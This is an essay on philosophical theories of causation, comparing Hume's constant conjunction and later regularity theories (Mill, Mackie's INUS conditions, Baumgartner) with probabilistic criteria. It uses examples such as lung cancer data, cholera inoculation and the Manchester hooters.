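# Probabilistic Causation and Hume's Constant Conjunction

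## Causes, regularities and conditional probabilities

The best-known theory of causation comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that one event causes another when events like the second always follow events like the first. Philosophers call this pattern constant conjunction. A regularity theory is any account on which causation consists only in patterns of what follows what, with no further power or necessity behind them. The newer probabilistic theories of causation set a weaker condition, on which C causes E when E is more probable given C than given not-C.

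Smoking and lung cancer are the usual test case. Weber, Sarich and colleagues (2021), in *Cancer incidence and cancer death in relation to tobacco smoking*, followed 229,028 people aged 45 or over in New South Wales, Australia. They estimated that 14 per cent of current smokers will develop lung cancer by the age of 80, against 1.0 per cent of people who have never smoked. Among people who smoke more than 35 cigarettes a day, the figure is 26.4 per cent, so nearly three in four of these smokers either reach 80 without the disease or die of something else first. *778 Risk of 27 cancer types in relation to tobacco smoking* (2021), a conference abstract from the same cohort, gives lifetime figures of 20 per cent for current smokers and 1.6 per cent for people who have never smoked.

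Taken literally, Hume's account implies that smoking does not cause lung cancer, because most smokers never get it. A defender can reply that "smoking" is short for a fuller condition, smoking plus a certain genetic make-up and whatever else is needed, which lung cancer always follows. On the probabilistic account, smoking does cause lung cancer, because 14 per cent of smokers get it, compared with 1 per cent of never-smokers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) explains that neither the smokers who stay healthy nor the never-smokers who get lung cancer count against this conclusion.

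Other causes, like tobacco, are not always followed by their effects. In *Probabilistic Causality* (1980), Wesley Salmon gives examples from daily life. A skid on an icy patch causes an accident, though many cars have crossed the same patch safely, and low doses of radiation cause leukaemia in a small percentage of the people who receive them. According to *Probability and Causality* (1982), a doctoral dissertation on the early theories, such examples led most writers on the subject to want to replace Hume's constant conjunction with a condition on probabilities.

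### Conditional probability, independence and correlation

The phrase "more probable given C" refers to a conditional probability, and the standard definition makes that a ratio:

P(E|C) = P(C & E) / P(C), provided P(C) is above zero.

The conditional probability of E given C is the probability that C and E both occur, divided by the probability that C occurs. A table of counts illustrates this. The Guangzhou Biobank Cohort Study in China followed 30,404 people for about twenty years, and *External Validation of Lung Cancer Prediction Models Combining Epidemiological Predictors* gives the outcome. Let C be having ever smoked and E be a diagnosis of lung cancer.

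| | Lung cancer (E) | No lung cancer (not-E) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever smoked (C) | 327 | 5,499 | 5,826 |
| Never smoked (not-C) | 392 | 24,186 | 24,578 |
| Total | 719 | 29,685 | 30,404 |

Treat the proportions in the table as probabilities. Then P(C & E) is 327/30,404 and P(C) is 5,826/30,404. Dividing the first by the second cancels the 30,404 and leaves 327/5,826, or about 0.056. To condition on C, in other words, is to throw away every row but the smokers' and see what share of that row has the disease. The same step on the second row gives P(E|not-C) = 392/24,578, about 0.016. The gap between the two is the probability difference, written ΔP:

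ΔP = P(E|C) − P(E|not-C) ≈ 0.056 − 0.016 = 0.040.

Epidemiologists often report a ratio instead of ΔP. Here, smokers have about three and a half times the risk of never-smokers. The ratio is above one exactly when ΔP is above zero.

P(E|C) is easily confused with P(C|E), the share of lung cancer patients who had smoked. P(C|E) is 327/719, or about 0.45, which is eight times P(E|C). More than half of the patients in Guangzhou had never smoked, because never-smokers outnumbered smokers by more than four to one. It is also easy to misread "given C" as "if someone made C happen". The ratio is calculated by grouping people according to what they in fact did, and it carries no information about why they did it. The smokers in Guangzhou were about three years older on average than the never-smokers, and the people who developed lung cancer were older than those who did not, so some of the 0.040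 may be due to age. Raw counts also do not rule out a hidden gene that disposes people both to smoke and to fall ill, a possibility that the statistician R. A. Fisher took seriously in the 1950s.

Two events are independent when the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities, P(C & E) = P(C) × P(E), and correlated when it is not. Had smoking and lung cancer been independent in Guangzhou, about 138 people would have been both smokers and patients. There were 327. The link between correlation and ΔP is exact, and a line of algebra brings it out. P(E) is an average of P(E|C) and P(E|not-C), weighted by how common C and not-C are, and substituting that average for P(E) yields

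P(C & E) − P(C) × P(E) = P(C) × P(not-C) × ΔP.

If C has a probability strictly between 0 and 1, the two sides have the same sign. ΔP is therefore positive when the events are positively correlated, zero when they are independent, and negative when they are negatively correlated.

Patrick Suppes, one of the founders of the probabilistic approach, gives an example in which ΔP is negative. His *Conflicting Intuitions about Causality* (1984) uses data on 818 people from an old study of inoculation against cholera. The disease attacked 3 of the 279 people who were inoculated and 66 of the 539 who were not, so ΔP for being attacked is about 0.01 − 0.12, or −0.11. If the effect is instead *escaping* the disease, ΔP is +0.11. All these definitions also apply within a subgroup. For example, one can check whether smoking and lung cancer are correlated among people over 60 by counting only those people.

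### General and singular causation

A claim of general causation, such as "Smoking causes lung cancer", relates kinds of event. A claim of singular causation relates particular events, as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on probabilistic causation, "Jill's heavy smoking during the 2000s caused her to develop lung cancer". (Many authors say "type" and "token" causation, or call the second "actual" causation.) Unlike the general claim, the claim about Jill cannot be true unless she smoked heavily and developed lung cancer.

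General and singular causal claims do not entail one another. Max Kistler (2024), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, points out that even if smoking causes lung cancer in a population, it does not follow that Jill, who smokes, will get the disease, or that smoking was the cause if she does. Some people get lung cancer without ever having smoked, so whatever gave it to them could also have given it to Jill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), a prominent view is that general and singular causation are different relations, while other philosophers think there is only the singular relation and that general claims are loose generalisations about its instances.

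The distinction matters for any comparison with Hume, because the two accounts start from different levels. Hume's definition is about a particular object and the one that follows it, and it adds the general condition that all objects similar to the first are followed by objects similar to the second. The probability condition is primarily about kinds. Kistler observes that most theories built on it do not try to analyze particular events, and there is no settled practice among those that do. According to Hitchcock (1993), Ellery Eells uses the probability account for general causation and has a separate theory for single cases, Paul Humphreys offers a variant of it as a theory of single cases, and Suppes in 1970 seems to have meant his version to be neutral between the two.

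### Reductive analysis

Hume's definition and the probability condition can each serve as a reductive analysis of causation, meaning one that defines causation without using any causal notion. "Always followed by" and "more probable given" contain no causal term. "C causes E when C produces E" is not reductive, because "produces" here means "causes". Other definitions use causal notions less obviously. Nancy Cartwright proposed in 1979 that C causes E when C raises the probability of E with the other causes of E held fixed, except those that lie between C and E. As Kistler notes, causes appear in this condition, so the proposal does not analyse causation in terms of probabilities alone.

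Hume wanted a definition of this kind because of his view of where ideas come from. He held that every idea copies some earlier impression, by which he meant a sensation or feeling, so he looked for the impression behind the idea of a power that ties cause to effect. When one billiard ball strikes another, you see the first ball move and then the second, but however closely you look, you see nothing that joins the two movements. Hume found the same gap between deciding to move an arm and the arm moving. "All events seem entirely loose and separate", he wrote in Section VII of the *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, which Renascence Editions reproduces online. If he was right, defining a cause as whatever has the power to bring about its effect explains the word by something of which nobody has any idea. A definition based on which events follow which at least uses what people can observe.

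The logical empiricists of the twentieth century, who required that scientific facts be observable at least in principle, kept this motive. Kistler quotes one of them, Rudolf Carnap, as saying that a causal statement describes an observed regularity of nature and "nothing more". Other motives have less to do with meaning. Statisticians would like to draw causal conclusions from data, which come as frequencies. If causation were some pattern of probabilities, they could in principle work out what causes what from enough data. Hans Reichenbach, who published the first fully developed probabilistic theory in 1956, wanted to explain the direction of time by the direction of causation. Salmon explains that Reichenbach therefore could not include "causes come before their effects" in his definition of a cause, though Suppes and the statistician I. J. Good both did.

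Philosophers dispute whether causation reduces to anything else. Those who think it does have proposed reducing it to physical processes, mechanisms and the dispositions of things, as well as to regularities and probabilities. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, doubts instead that there is a single causal relation to analyze. He thinks events are connected in many ways and that a philosophical account should aim to capture this variety.

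### Three readings of probability

A definition of causation in terms of probabilities is only as clear, and as free of causal notions, as those probabilities. The rules for calculating with probabilities don't settle what a statement such as "the probability is 14 per cent" is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sets out the rival answers, three of which matter for causation.

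On the frequency reading, a probability is a proportion. Saying that a smoker has a 14 per cent probability of lung cancer means that 14 in every 100 smokers get it. In the nineteenth century, John Venn identified probability with the proportion in an actual, finite class. Reichenbach and Richard von Mises instead used the value that the proportion would approach if the series of cases went on for ever, partly because short runs can mislead (a fair coin can land heads nine times in ten). Either way, the probability belongs to a class and varies with the class. Crispo, Brennan and colleagues (2004), in *The cumulative risk of lung cancer among current, ex- and never-smokers*, estimated the risk by age 75 at 15.7 per cent for continuing male smokers in the UK and 6.6 per cent for those in Sweden. For a Swedish smoker who has moved to London, the frequency reading gives several probabilities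 and no obvious way to choose among them. Von Mises accepted this and said that the probability of one person's death has no meaning.

On the second reading, a probability is a physical chance, or propensity, meaning a tendency of the set-up to produce a certain outcome. Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1910 that a die has a "would-be", much as a person has a habit, and Karl Popper revived the idea in the 1950s. This reading suits singular causation, because a single atom can have a chance of decaying this year even if it is the only one of its kind. In the smoking case, it does not settle whether the 14 per cent reflects a real chance in each smoker's body or results from mixing people who were bound to fall ill with people who were bound not to.

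The third reading treats probability as degree of belief. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti measured belief by betting: someone whose degree of belief is 0.14 regards 14 cents as the fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if this smoker gets lung cancer. To be consistent, such prices must obey the rules of probability, but two consistent people can still disagree, and it would be odd if a causal relation varied with the believer. To address this, David Lewis proposed in 1980 that a rational person who knows the chance of an event, and has no better information, must believe in it to exactly that degree.

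Most philosophers who proposed probabilistic theories of causation have wanted causal relations to be objective, so they have interpreted probabilities as frequencies or propensities. Reichenbach and Salmon used frequencies. Brian Skyrms, in 1980, used the degrees of belief of a certain kind of rational agent. Suppes is harder to classify. In 1970 he treated probability as a feature of a scientific model, and by 1984 he described himself as closer to a Bayesian, who interprets probabilities as degrees of belief, than to a frequentist. The choice of interpretation also affects how close a theory is to Hume's. A finite frequency is a count of things that happened, which is all that Hume's own definition uses. A propensity is a tendency in things to bring about an outcome, and anyone who defines causes by propensities has to explain how a propensity differs from the power Hume looked for and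 could not find.

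## Hume's constant conjunction and later regularity theories

Hume arrived at constant conjunction while looking for the source of the idea of necessary connection, a tie that makes the effect unavoidable once the cause has occurred. He first describes this search in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), in the section *Of the Idea of Necessary Connection* (Standard Ebooks edition). In any single pair of cause and effect, he can observe only that the two are contiguous (next to each other in space and time) and that the cause comes first.

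Comparing many such pairs adds only their constant conjunction. Hume must then explain why people form the idea of a necessary connection only after seeing a pairing many times, when the fiftieth case contains nothing that was missing from the first. The cases don't affect one another either, since today's collision of two billiard balls could have happened without last year's. He concludes that the repetition changes the observer. After enough cases, seeing the first object makes the observer expect the second, and the idea of necessary connection comes from feeling compelled to pass from one to the other. Necessity, he writes, "is something, that exists in the mind, not in objects". He expected readers to protest, "What! the efficacy of causes lie in the determination of the mind!"

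*Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion*, a section of the 1748 *Enquiry* available at Hume Texts Online, covers the same ground and puts more weight on an argument from prediction. If people could perceive the power in a cause, they could tell what it would do the first time they saw it. Nobody can do this, so nobody perceives the power. Hume also denies that people feel a power in their own will, based on further observations. People learn only by experience that the will moves the tongue and fingers but not the heart or liver. A man who has just lost the use of an arm feels as able to move it as a healthy man does. The will also moves the arm only by first acting on muscles and nerves, which most people know nothing about.

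Helen Beebee (2014), in *Hume and the Problem of Causation*, points out that Hume conflates two claims here. The stronger claim is that someone who sees a cause and its effect once perceives no tie between them. The weaker claim is that they perceive nothing in the cause from which they could have predicted the effect. The argument from prediction supports only the weaker claim. Beebee gives the example of a dog tied to a lamppost, where you can't see the tie until you can see both the dog and the lamppost. A tie between cause and effect might likewise be visible only once both have occurred, and then it would not help anyone predict the effect. Elizabeth Anscombe argued in 1971 that people do perceive causation in single cases, and Hume's argument from prediction does not refute her. The only support he has against her view is his own report of what he finds when he looks for a tie.

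### Two definitions and eight rules

Hume gives two definitions of a cause in the *Treatise*. In the first, a cause is an object "precedent and contiguous to another", where all objects like it stand in the same relations to objects like the other. The second definition keeps priority and contiguity but replaces the general pattern with a habit of thought, so that the idea of the one object "determines the mind to form the idea of the other". The versions in the *Enquiry* are shorter and leave out contiguity. There, Hume says that when we call a string's vibration the cause of a sound, we mean either that similar sounds have followed all similar vibrations or that the mind, on perceiving the vibration, expects the sound.

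These definitions do not cover the same cases. As Beebee notes, two kinds of event can be constantly conjoined without anyone having observed it, in which case nobody has the habit. Someone can also acquire the habit from an unrepresentative run of cases when there are exceptions elsewhere. To reconcile the definitions, Don Garrett reads the second as describing an ideal observer who sees only representative samples. In an earlier paper, *Hume's Two Definitions* (2011), Beebee argues that the definitions describe two mental procedures for reaching causal judgements, one that compares ideas and one that associates them. On that reading, the definitions need not cover the same cases.

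In the *Enquiry*, Hume follows his first definition with a clause that he presents as a restatement but that makes a different claim: "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Suppose that dropping a lit match in a petrol store always starts a fire, and that tonight lightning strikes the store a second after somebody drops one. The regularity holds, but the lightning would have started a fire without the match. Holger Andreas and Mario Günther (2024), in *A Regularity Theory of Causation*, connect the definition with regularity theories and the added clause with counterfactual theories, on which an effect would not have occurred without its cause. David Lewis took up the added clause in 1973.

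The next section of the *Treatise*, *Rules by which to judge of causes and effects*, tells the reader how to apply all this. It opens with the claim that "any thing may produce any thing", because nothing except experience rules out any pairing of cause and effect. Eight rules follow:

1. Cause and effect must be contiguous in space and time.
2. The cause must come before the effect.
3. There must be a constant union between them, and it is "chiefly this quality" that makes the relation causal.
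4. The same cause always produces the same effect, and the same effect comes only from the same cause.
5. When different objects produce the same effect, they do so through some quality they share.
6. When similar objects have different effects, the reason is something in which they differ (so Hume treats an irregular cause as a sign of a hidden difference).
7. When an effect grows and shrinks with its cause, each part of the cause produces a part of the effect.
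8. An object that exists complete for some time without the effect is not its sole cause and needs help from something else.

The fourth rule goes beyond the first definition, because it makes the conjunction run in both directions. Together with the fifth, it also narrows the gap between the definition and the added clause. The match and the lightning both start fires, so on Hume's rules the cause must be something they have in common, such as heat. Hume attaches a warning to the seventh rule against extrapolating from a few trials, since moderate heat gives pleasure but more of it gives pain. He admits that rules like these are easy to invent but "extremely difficult in their application", because most things in nature come mixed with many circumstances that the investigator has to separate by experiment.

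Scholars disagree over whether Hume thought regularity was all there is to causation. Stathis Psillos thinks that he did, "give or take a bit". Galen Strawson argued in 1989 that Hume believed in real causal powers and denied only that people can know their nature. He could cite dozens of passages, many from the *Enquiry*, in which Hume writes of secret powers and forces. Simon Blackburn proposed a third reading in 1990, on which people who call events causally connected are projecting their own habit of inference onto the world. Beebee concludes that the two definitions fit all three readings and so cannot settle the matter. Peter Millican's *Hume as Regularity Theorist – After All!* (2024) defends the traditional regularity reading with passages that he thinks others have neglected. One is the eight rules, which concern regularities and do not mention anyone's habits of thought. In another,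 on free will, Hume defines necessity itself in two ways, one of them as constant conjunction, and argues that nobody has an idea of any further necessity in matter. This second passage is a difficulty for Strawson, since Hume's argument fails if people can think about a deeper necessity. It does not quite show that Hume denied there was one, because something might exist even if people have no idea of it.

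### The theory as three conditions

Whatever Hume believed, later philosophers took a theory from his first definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) states it as three conditions. Let c and e be particular events of the kinds C and E. Then c causes e exactly when

1. c is contiguous with e in space and time, directly or through a chain of events;
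2. c occurs before e; and
3. an event of kind E follows every event of kind C.

None of these conditions involves a power or a necessity. Under the third, a cause is sufficient for its effect only in the sense that events like the cause are in fact always followed by events like the effect. Causal relations therefore consist only of particular events and their positions in space and time, so two worlds with the same events at the same places and times would have the same causes. Psillos (2007), in *The Next Best Thing*, describes the regularity view as an attempt "to remove efficiency from causation".

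The theory also explains how people can find causes. They can observe that two events are next to each other and that one came first, and they can test whether the pattern is general by observing more cases. Nobody can observe every case, so a causal claim always goes beyond the evidence for it, as does any general claim about nature. Someone who believes in hidden powers must also show how the evidence bears on something that nobody can observe.

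Hume's account has several problems. The third condition requires a way of sorting events into kinds, but any two events are alike in some respects and different in others. It also makes each causal relation depend on what happens elsewhere, which is a difficulty for one-off events such as the extinction of the dinosaurs. Finally, some regularities are not causal. A cock crows before every sunrise but does not make the sun rise. *The regularity view of laws* gives the example of night, which always follows day but is not caused by it. Later proponents of the theory have mostly tried to exclude such cases without bringing back the powers that Hume had removed.

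### Mill: further conditions and laws

John Stuart Mill revised Hume's account in 1843. He observed that effects usually depend on several factors at once, some of which must be present and others absent. A struck match, for example, lights only if there is oxygen and the match is not wet. Mill in effect generalised Hume's eighth rule by defining the cause as the whole collection of factors that together suffice for the effect. A single factor that sometimes fails to produce the effect is therefore no exception to the regularity.

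His other change was to require that the regularity be a law of nature. The cock-crow and the sunrise go together only by accident, so the one does not cause the other. This answer depends on what a law is. If a law is a regularity that holds because of some necessity in nature, the theory relies on necessity after all. Mill held that laws are just the most general regularities, from which the others follow. Frank Ramsey in 1928 and Lewis in 1973 developed this idea into the best-system account. The truths about the world can be organised into many different deductive systems, each with some general statements as axioms and the rest as consequences. Simple systems may contain little information, while more informative ones may need a long list of axioms. The laws are the general statements that belong to every system with the best balance of simplicity and information.

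On this account, the cock-crow regularity is not a law. Astronomy already covers when the sun rises, so an axiom about cocks would lengthen the system and add almost no information. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, what counts as simple, and how much information is worth losing for simplicity, may depend partly on the people organising the system. The regularities would exist without people, but which of them are laws, and therefore what causes what, might depend partly on us. Sorting events into kinds raises the same difficulty. If events count as similar when they fall under the same law, any subjectivity in the laws carries over to similarity. Lewis avoided this by assuming that some properties are more natural than others, without defining "natural" further.

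### Mackie: INUS conditions

Mill's theory does not match the way people usually speak. After a house burns down, an investigator reports that a short circuit caused the fire, not that the cause was a short circuit together with oxygen and the lack of a sprinkler. In 1965 and again in 1974, J. L. Mackie worked out what such a report could mean on a regularity theory.

There are several ways for a house to burn down. One is a short circuit in the presence of oxygen and the absence of a sprinkler. Another is an arsonist with petrol, again in the presence of oxygen. A third begins with a burning tree that falls on the house. Each of these is a cluster of factors. If the list of clusters is complete, then the house burns down exactly when at least one of them is present:

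(short circuit & oxygen & no sprinkler) or (arsonist & petrol & oxygen) or (burning tree & …) ↔ fire

The double arrow means "exactly when". The short circuit has four features in this formula:

- It is **insufficient** for the fire, because a sprinkler would have put the fire out.
- It is a **non-redundant** part of its cluster, because oxygen and the lack of a sprinkler do not burn down a house without it.
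- The cluster is **unnecessary** for the fire, because an arsonist could have started one instead.
- The cluster is **sufficient** for the fire.

Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition, for an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. On his theory, a factor causes an effect on a particular occasion when it is at least an INUS condition of that effect and all the other factors in its cluster are present. "At least" allows for simpler cases, such as a factor that is sufficient by itself.

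By this definition, oxygen also caused the fire. Mackie replied that causes are relative to a causal field, a background that the speaker takes for granted. Someone who asks why this house burned down when its neighbours did not takes oxygen for granted, so oxygen is not a candidate cause. Mackie accepted some odd results. A person's birth is not a cause of their death if the field includes their having been alive, but one can contrive a field in which it is.

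A defender of Hume can use INUS conditions to make the reply about smoking precise, by saying that smoking may be a non-redundant part of some cluster that lung cancer always follows. The definition also explains how people reason from effects to causes, although allowing this backward reasoning is the theory's main weakness. If the house has burned down and there was no arsonist or falling tree, the first cluster must have been present, so there was a short circuit.

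### The Manchester hooters

Mackie saw that his own theory of causation wrongly implies that factory hooters in Manchester send workers in London home. In his example, adapted from Bertrand Russell, the hooters sound at five o'clock, and a moment later the Londoners stop work and go home.

The argument needs seven letters:

- F: it is five o'clock.
- G: the Manchester hooters are in working order.
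- X: something else, such as a fire drill, sets off the Manchester hooters.
- M: the Manchester hooters sound.
- H: the arrangements for stopping work at five are in place in London.
- Y: something else, such as a power cut, sends the London workers home.
- L: the London workers leave.

The true causes of the two effects give two regularities:

(F & G) or X ↔ M

(F & H) or Y ↔ L

Consider the cluster M & not-X & H, which includes the Manchester hooters, and suppose that all three factors are present. The hooters have sounded, so by the first regularity either it is five o'clock and they are working, or something else set them off. Nothing else did, so it is five o'clock. By the second regularity, the London workers leave if it is five o'clock and the London arrangements are in place. Both conditions hold, so the cluster is sufficient for their leaving.

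Each part of the cluster is needed. Without M, it could be any time of day; without not-X, the hooters might have sounded for a fire drill at three; and without H, London might be on holiday. The cluster as a whole is unnecessary, since a power cut could also send the workers home. So the sounding of the Manchester hooters is an INUS condition of the London workers' leaving, and because the other factors in its cluster are present on any ordinary working day, it is a cause by Mackie's definition.

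Mill's appeal to laws does not solve this problem. On Lewis's version of the best-system account, whatever follows from the laws is itself a law. The two regularities above together imply that the London workers leave whenever M, not-X and H are all present, so if those regularities are laws, this one is too.

Mackie took the example to show that his theory was at best incomplete, because it lacked an account of causal priority. As a first approximation, he proposed that one event is causally prior to another if someone could have prevented the second by preventing the first. The Manchester hooters fail this test, since silencing them would not have kept anyone at work in London. But preventing something is a way of causing it not to happen, so the test uses the notion Mackie wanted to define. His final version does not mention agents. It counts one event as causally prior to another if there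 was a time at which the first was already fixed and the second was not, though Mackie did not think this version succeeded.

Other philosophers, including Richard Wright in 1985 and Michael Strevens in 2007, have required that a cluster be *causally* sufficient for the effect. Lawyers now use Wright's version, the NESS test, on which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Requiring causal sufficiency excludes the hooters, because M, not-X and H guarantee the workers' departure without causing it. But the definition is no longer reductive unless someone can explain causal sufficiency in non-causal terms.

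### Removing the redundant condition

Gerd Graßhoff and Michael May found a way in 2001 to exclude the hooters without using any causal notion. Mackie had required that no factor in a cluster be redundant. They applied the same requirement one level up, so that no cluster in the list may be redundant either. With the spurious cluster included, the regularity for the London workers is

(M & not-X & H) or (F & H) or Y ↔ L

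To test a cluster, delete it and check whether the remaining ones still cover every case in which the workers leave. Four occasions are enough to illustrate the test:

| Occasion | M & not-X & H | F & H | Y | London workers leave (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five o'clock on an ordinary day | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Five o'clock, Manchester hooters broken | no | yes | no | yes |
| Three o'clock, power cut in London | no | no | yes | yes |
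| Three o'clock, fire drill in Manchester | no | no | no | no |

Only the cluster with the Manchester hooters is redundant. Without it, every row where the workers leave still has a "yes" under F & H or under Y. Deleting F & H leaves the second row unexplained, and deleting Y leaves the third. The cluster with the hooters is redundant because F & H is present whenever it is, but not the other way round. Deleting it leaves the regularity (F & H) or Y ↔ L, which does not contain the hooters, so they do not count as a cause.

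The test depends on what actually happens. If the Manchester hooters always sounded at five and at no other time, M and F would always occur together. M could then replace F in the regularity for the London workers, and the pattern of events would fit both versions equally well. To rule out such cases, the proposal must assume that every effect has at least two alternative causes.

The same assumption helps determine the direction of causation. Each cluster is sufficient for the fire, but we can infer from the fire only that some cluster was present, not which one. Graßhoff and May use this asymmetry to tell causes from effects. It disappears when an effect has only one possible cluster of causes.

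### Baumgartner and the limits of reduction

Whether a factor is redundant also depends on which other factors are on the list. If someone records when the hooters sound and when people leave work, but not the time of day, the hooters may not appear redundant. In 2013, Michael Baumgartner added a condition to address this problem. On his theory, C is a cause of E, at the level of kinds, when C belongs to a regularity for E that contains no redundant factors or clusters, and C remains in that regularity whatever suitable factors one adds to the list. The hooters drop out once the list includes the time of day.

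Baumgartner then defines causation between particular events in terms of an active causal route, roughly a chain of such regularities in which every link actually occurs. He needs this for cases of pre-emption, where a back-up cause goes unused. Suppose a hospital switches on its main generator, which powers the lights and keeps the emergency generator from starting. The emergency generator is armed, so the lights would be on whether or not the main generator was running. Arming the emergency generator is therefore sufficient for the lights to be on, and it counts as a cause on a simpler regularity theory that Lewis stated in 1973 in order to reject. It does not count as a cause on Baumgartner's theory, because the route from the arming to the lights runs through current from the emergency generator, and there was none. Andreas and Günther note that until recently no counterfactual theory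 handled all the standard cases that Baumgartner's theory handles.

Andreas and Günther object to the assumption that every effect has at least two alternative causes. They think a theory of causation should also give the right answer about a world in which some effect has only one possible cause, although the assumption may well be true of our world. Their own theory therefore requires that an effect can be inferred from its cause by reasoning only forwards, from causes to effects. Before working out what follows from a factor, they delete the regularity that lists the factor's own causes. In the hooters case, they delete (F & G) or X ↔ M before working out what follows from M. Without that regularity, nobody can reason from the sounding of the hooters back to its being five o'clock, so nothing follows about London. Where an effect has only one possible cause, the regularity alone does not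 determine which way is forwards. Andreas and Günther suggest settling this by time order, as Hume did, or by adding a further cause to the list, as Baumgartner does. They also require a cause to be deviant, or to depart from some norm, so their theory reduces causation to particular facts and norms together.

Both theories have since run into difficulties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baumgartner and Christoph Falk (2023) found a problem in Baumgartner's version and proposed solving it by also assuming causal uniqueness. Andreas and Günther's theory gives the expected answer in more cases than Baumgartner's, but in another 2024 paper they argue that such theories, including these two, cannot be both reductive and applicable to the cases that philosophers of causation usually discuss. They responded by giving up the reduction. Their later version starts from laws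 that already specify which factor is the effect, so it relies on a distinction that Hume's definition was meant to supply.

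## The probability-difference criterion

After Hume, regularity theorists kept the demand for patterns without exceptions and devised longer and longer conditions to meet it. Probabilistic theories drop the demand. The simplest of them is the probability-difference criterion:

C causes E exactly when P(E|C) > P(E|not-C).

This is the same as requiring ΔP to be above zero, by however small a margin.

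Some authors instead write the condition as P(E|C) > P(E), which compares the probability of E given C with the probability of E overall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Reichenbach, Suppes and Cartwright used this form, while Skyrms and Eells compared C with not-C. As long as P(C) lies strictly between 0 and 1, the two forms pick out the same causes. To prove this, write P(E) as an average over the cases with C and the cases without it:

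P(E) = P(C) × P(E|C) + P(not-C) × P(E|not-C).

Now subtract P(E) from P(E|C). Since 1 − P(C) equals P(not-C), the result is

P(E|C) − P(E) = P(not-C) × [P(E|C) − P(E|not-C)] = P(not-C) × ΔP.

P(not-C) is positive, so the left-hand side is above zero exactly when ΔP is.

The proof fails at the two extremes. If C never occurs, P(E|C) is undefined and neither form applies. If C always occurs, P(E|not-C) is undefined, but the second form still applies. P(E|C) then equals P(E), so C does not count as a cause.

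### Prima facie causes

Reichenbach and Suppes both thought the inequality was insufficient and added that no earlier event may screen C off from E. This means that C must still make a difference to the probability of E given any earlier event. Good published his theory in 1961 and 1962 and, as Salmon notes, was the only one of the three to measure how strong a cause is.

In *A probabilistic theory of causality*, Suppes (1970) wanted an account that would hold whether or not the world is deterministic. He first defined C as a prima facie cause of E when C occurs before E, P(C) is above zero, and P(E|C) > P(E). The inequality is symmetric, so without the time condition lung cancer would be a prima facie cause of smoking. A prima facie cause C is spurious if some earlier set of alternatives screens it off from E, and genuine otherwise.

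Suppes's definition does not require C or E to happen. Wolfgang Spohn (1983), in *Probabilistic causality*, explains that Suppes was defining potential causal relations, which become actual if the events occur. Spohn prefers to require both events to occur, which makes the definition one of singular causation.

In 1984, Suppes used a study of 8,278 Norwegian men to illustrate how little a prima facie cause establishes. Researchers had estimated the men's vitamin A intake from a questionnaire and then checked their names against the national cancer registry. By March 1973, 14 of the 2,642 men with a low intake had developed one of the types of lung cancer under study, compared with 5 of the other 5,636. The probability of the disease was 0.0053 given a low intake and 0.0023 overall, which makes low intake a prima facie cause. But the result rests on 19 patients, and Suppes thought it called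 for more research before anyone advised heavy smokers to eat carrots.

### Inoculation against cholera

Suppes's cholera figures come from Greenwood and Yule (1915), in *The Statistics of Anti-typhoid and Anti-cholera Inoculations*. They took them in turn from Haffkine, who had inoculated people in Calcutta between 1894 and 1896 with live cholera bacteria. If C is inoculation and E is escaping the disease, then P(E|C) is 276/279, or 0.989, and P(E|not-C) is 473/539, or 0.878. Of all 818 people, 749 escaped, so P(E) is 0.916. (Suppes prints 0.912, a slip in the arithmetic.)

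Both forms of the inequality hold. The gap between the inoculated and the others is 0.112, while the gap between the inoculated and everyone is 0.074. As the proof implies, the second gap is about 0.66 times the first, because 66 per cent of the people were not inoculated. If Haffkine had inoculated 90 per cent of them, with the same proportions escaping in each group, the second gap would have been only 0.011. The two forms therefore give the same answer on whether inoculation is a cause, but only the first, ΔP, is unaffected by how many people received it.

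One can also express the result as a ratio of risks. Of the inoculated people, 1.1 per cent caught cholera, compared with 12.2 per cent of the others, so going without inoculation multiplied the risk by 11.4. The ratio of the probabilities of escaping cholera is only 0.989/0.878, or 1.13. The ratio therefore depends heavily on which outcome one counts, whereas the difference is 0.112 either way, apart from its sign.

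Greenwood and Yule calculated that if inoculation and attack were independent, chance would produce so uneven a table less than once in ten thousand times. They still did not conclude that inoculation worked. For a valid inference, they required three further things:

1. The two groups must be alike in every respect that affects the risk. Volunteers for inoculation, for example, may be more careful about hygiene than other people.
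2. The two groups must be equally exposed to the disease.
3. Nobody may decide whether a doubtful case counts as inoculated by looking at whether the person fell ill. Sticker, a contemporary critic, called it an open secret that people compiling inoculation statistics chose the most favourable examples.

They illustrated the second requirement with an injection that has no effect. Suppose that 1,000 people each run a 1 per cent risk of infection in each of three weeks. At the start of each week, a doctor injects coloured water into fifty people who are still healthy and have not had the injection. After three weeks, about 20 in every 1,000 of the injected and 31 in every 1,000 of the others have been infected. The water appears to protect people because anyone who falls ill before their turn counts as not injected. ΔP for escaping infection is about 0.01, and the injections come before the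 outcome, so the coloured water is a prima facie cause of escaping infection.

Greenwood and Yule could not tell whether Haffkine's two groups were comparable. They concluded that the Calcutta figures, together with two other sets, established "a presumption in favour" of the inoculation. That is close to what Suppes meant by "prima facie", though Greenwood and Yule's requirements for comparing groups concern how investigators collect data and do not appear in his definition.

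### Sufficiency, necessity and constant conjunction

Constant conjunction requires that P(E|C) = 1 but does not restrict P(E|not-C), so without the cause the effect may occur often, rarely or never. The probability-difference criterion requires only that P(E|C) be greater than P(E|not-C).

Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, use two quantities that make the comparison exact. The sufficiency of C for E is P(E|C), and it equals 1 when E always accompanies C. The necessity of C for E is 1 − P(E|not-C), and it equals 1 when E never occurs without C. Substituting these into the definition of ΔP gives

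ΔP = sufficiency + necessity − 1.

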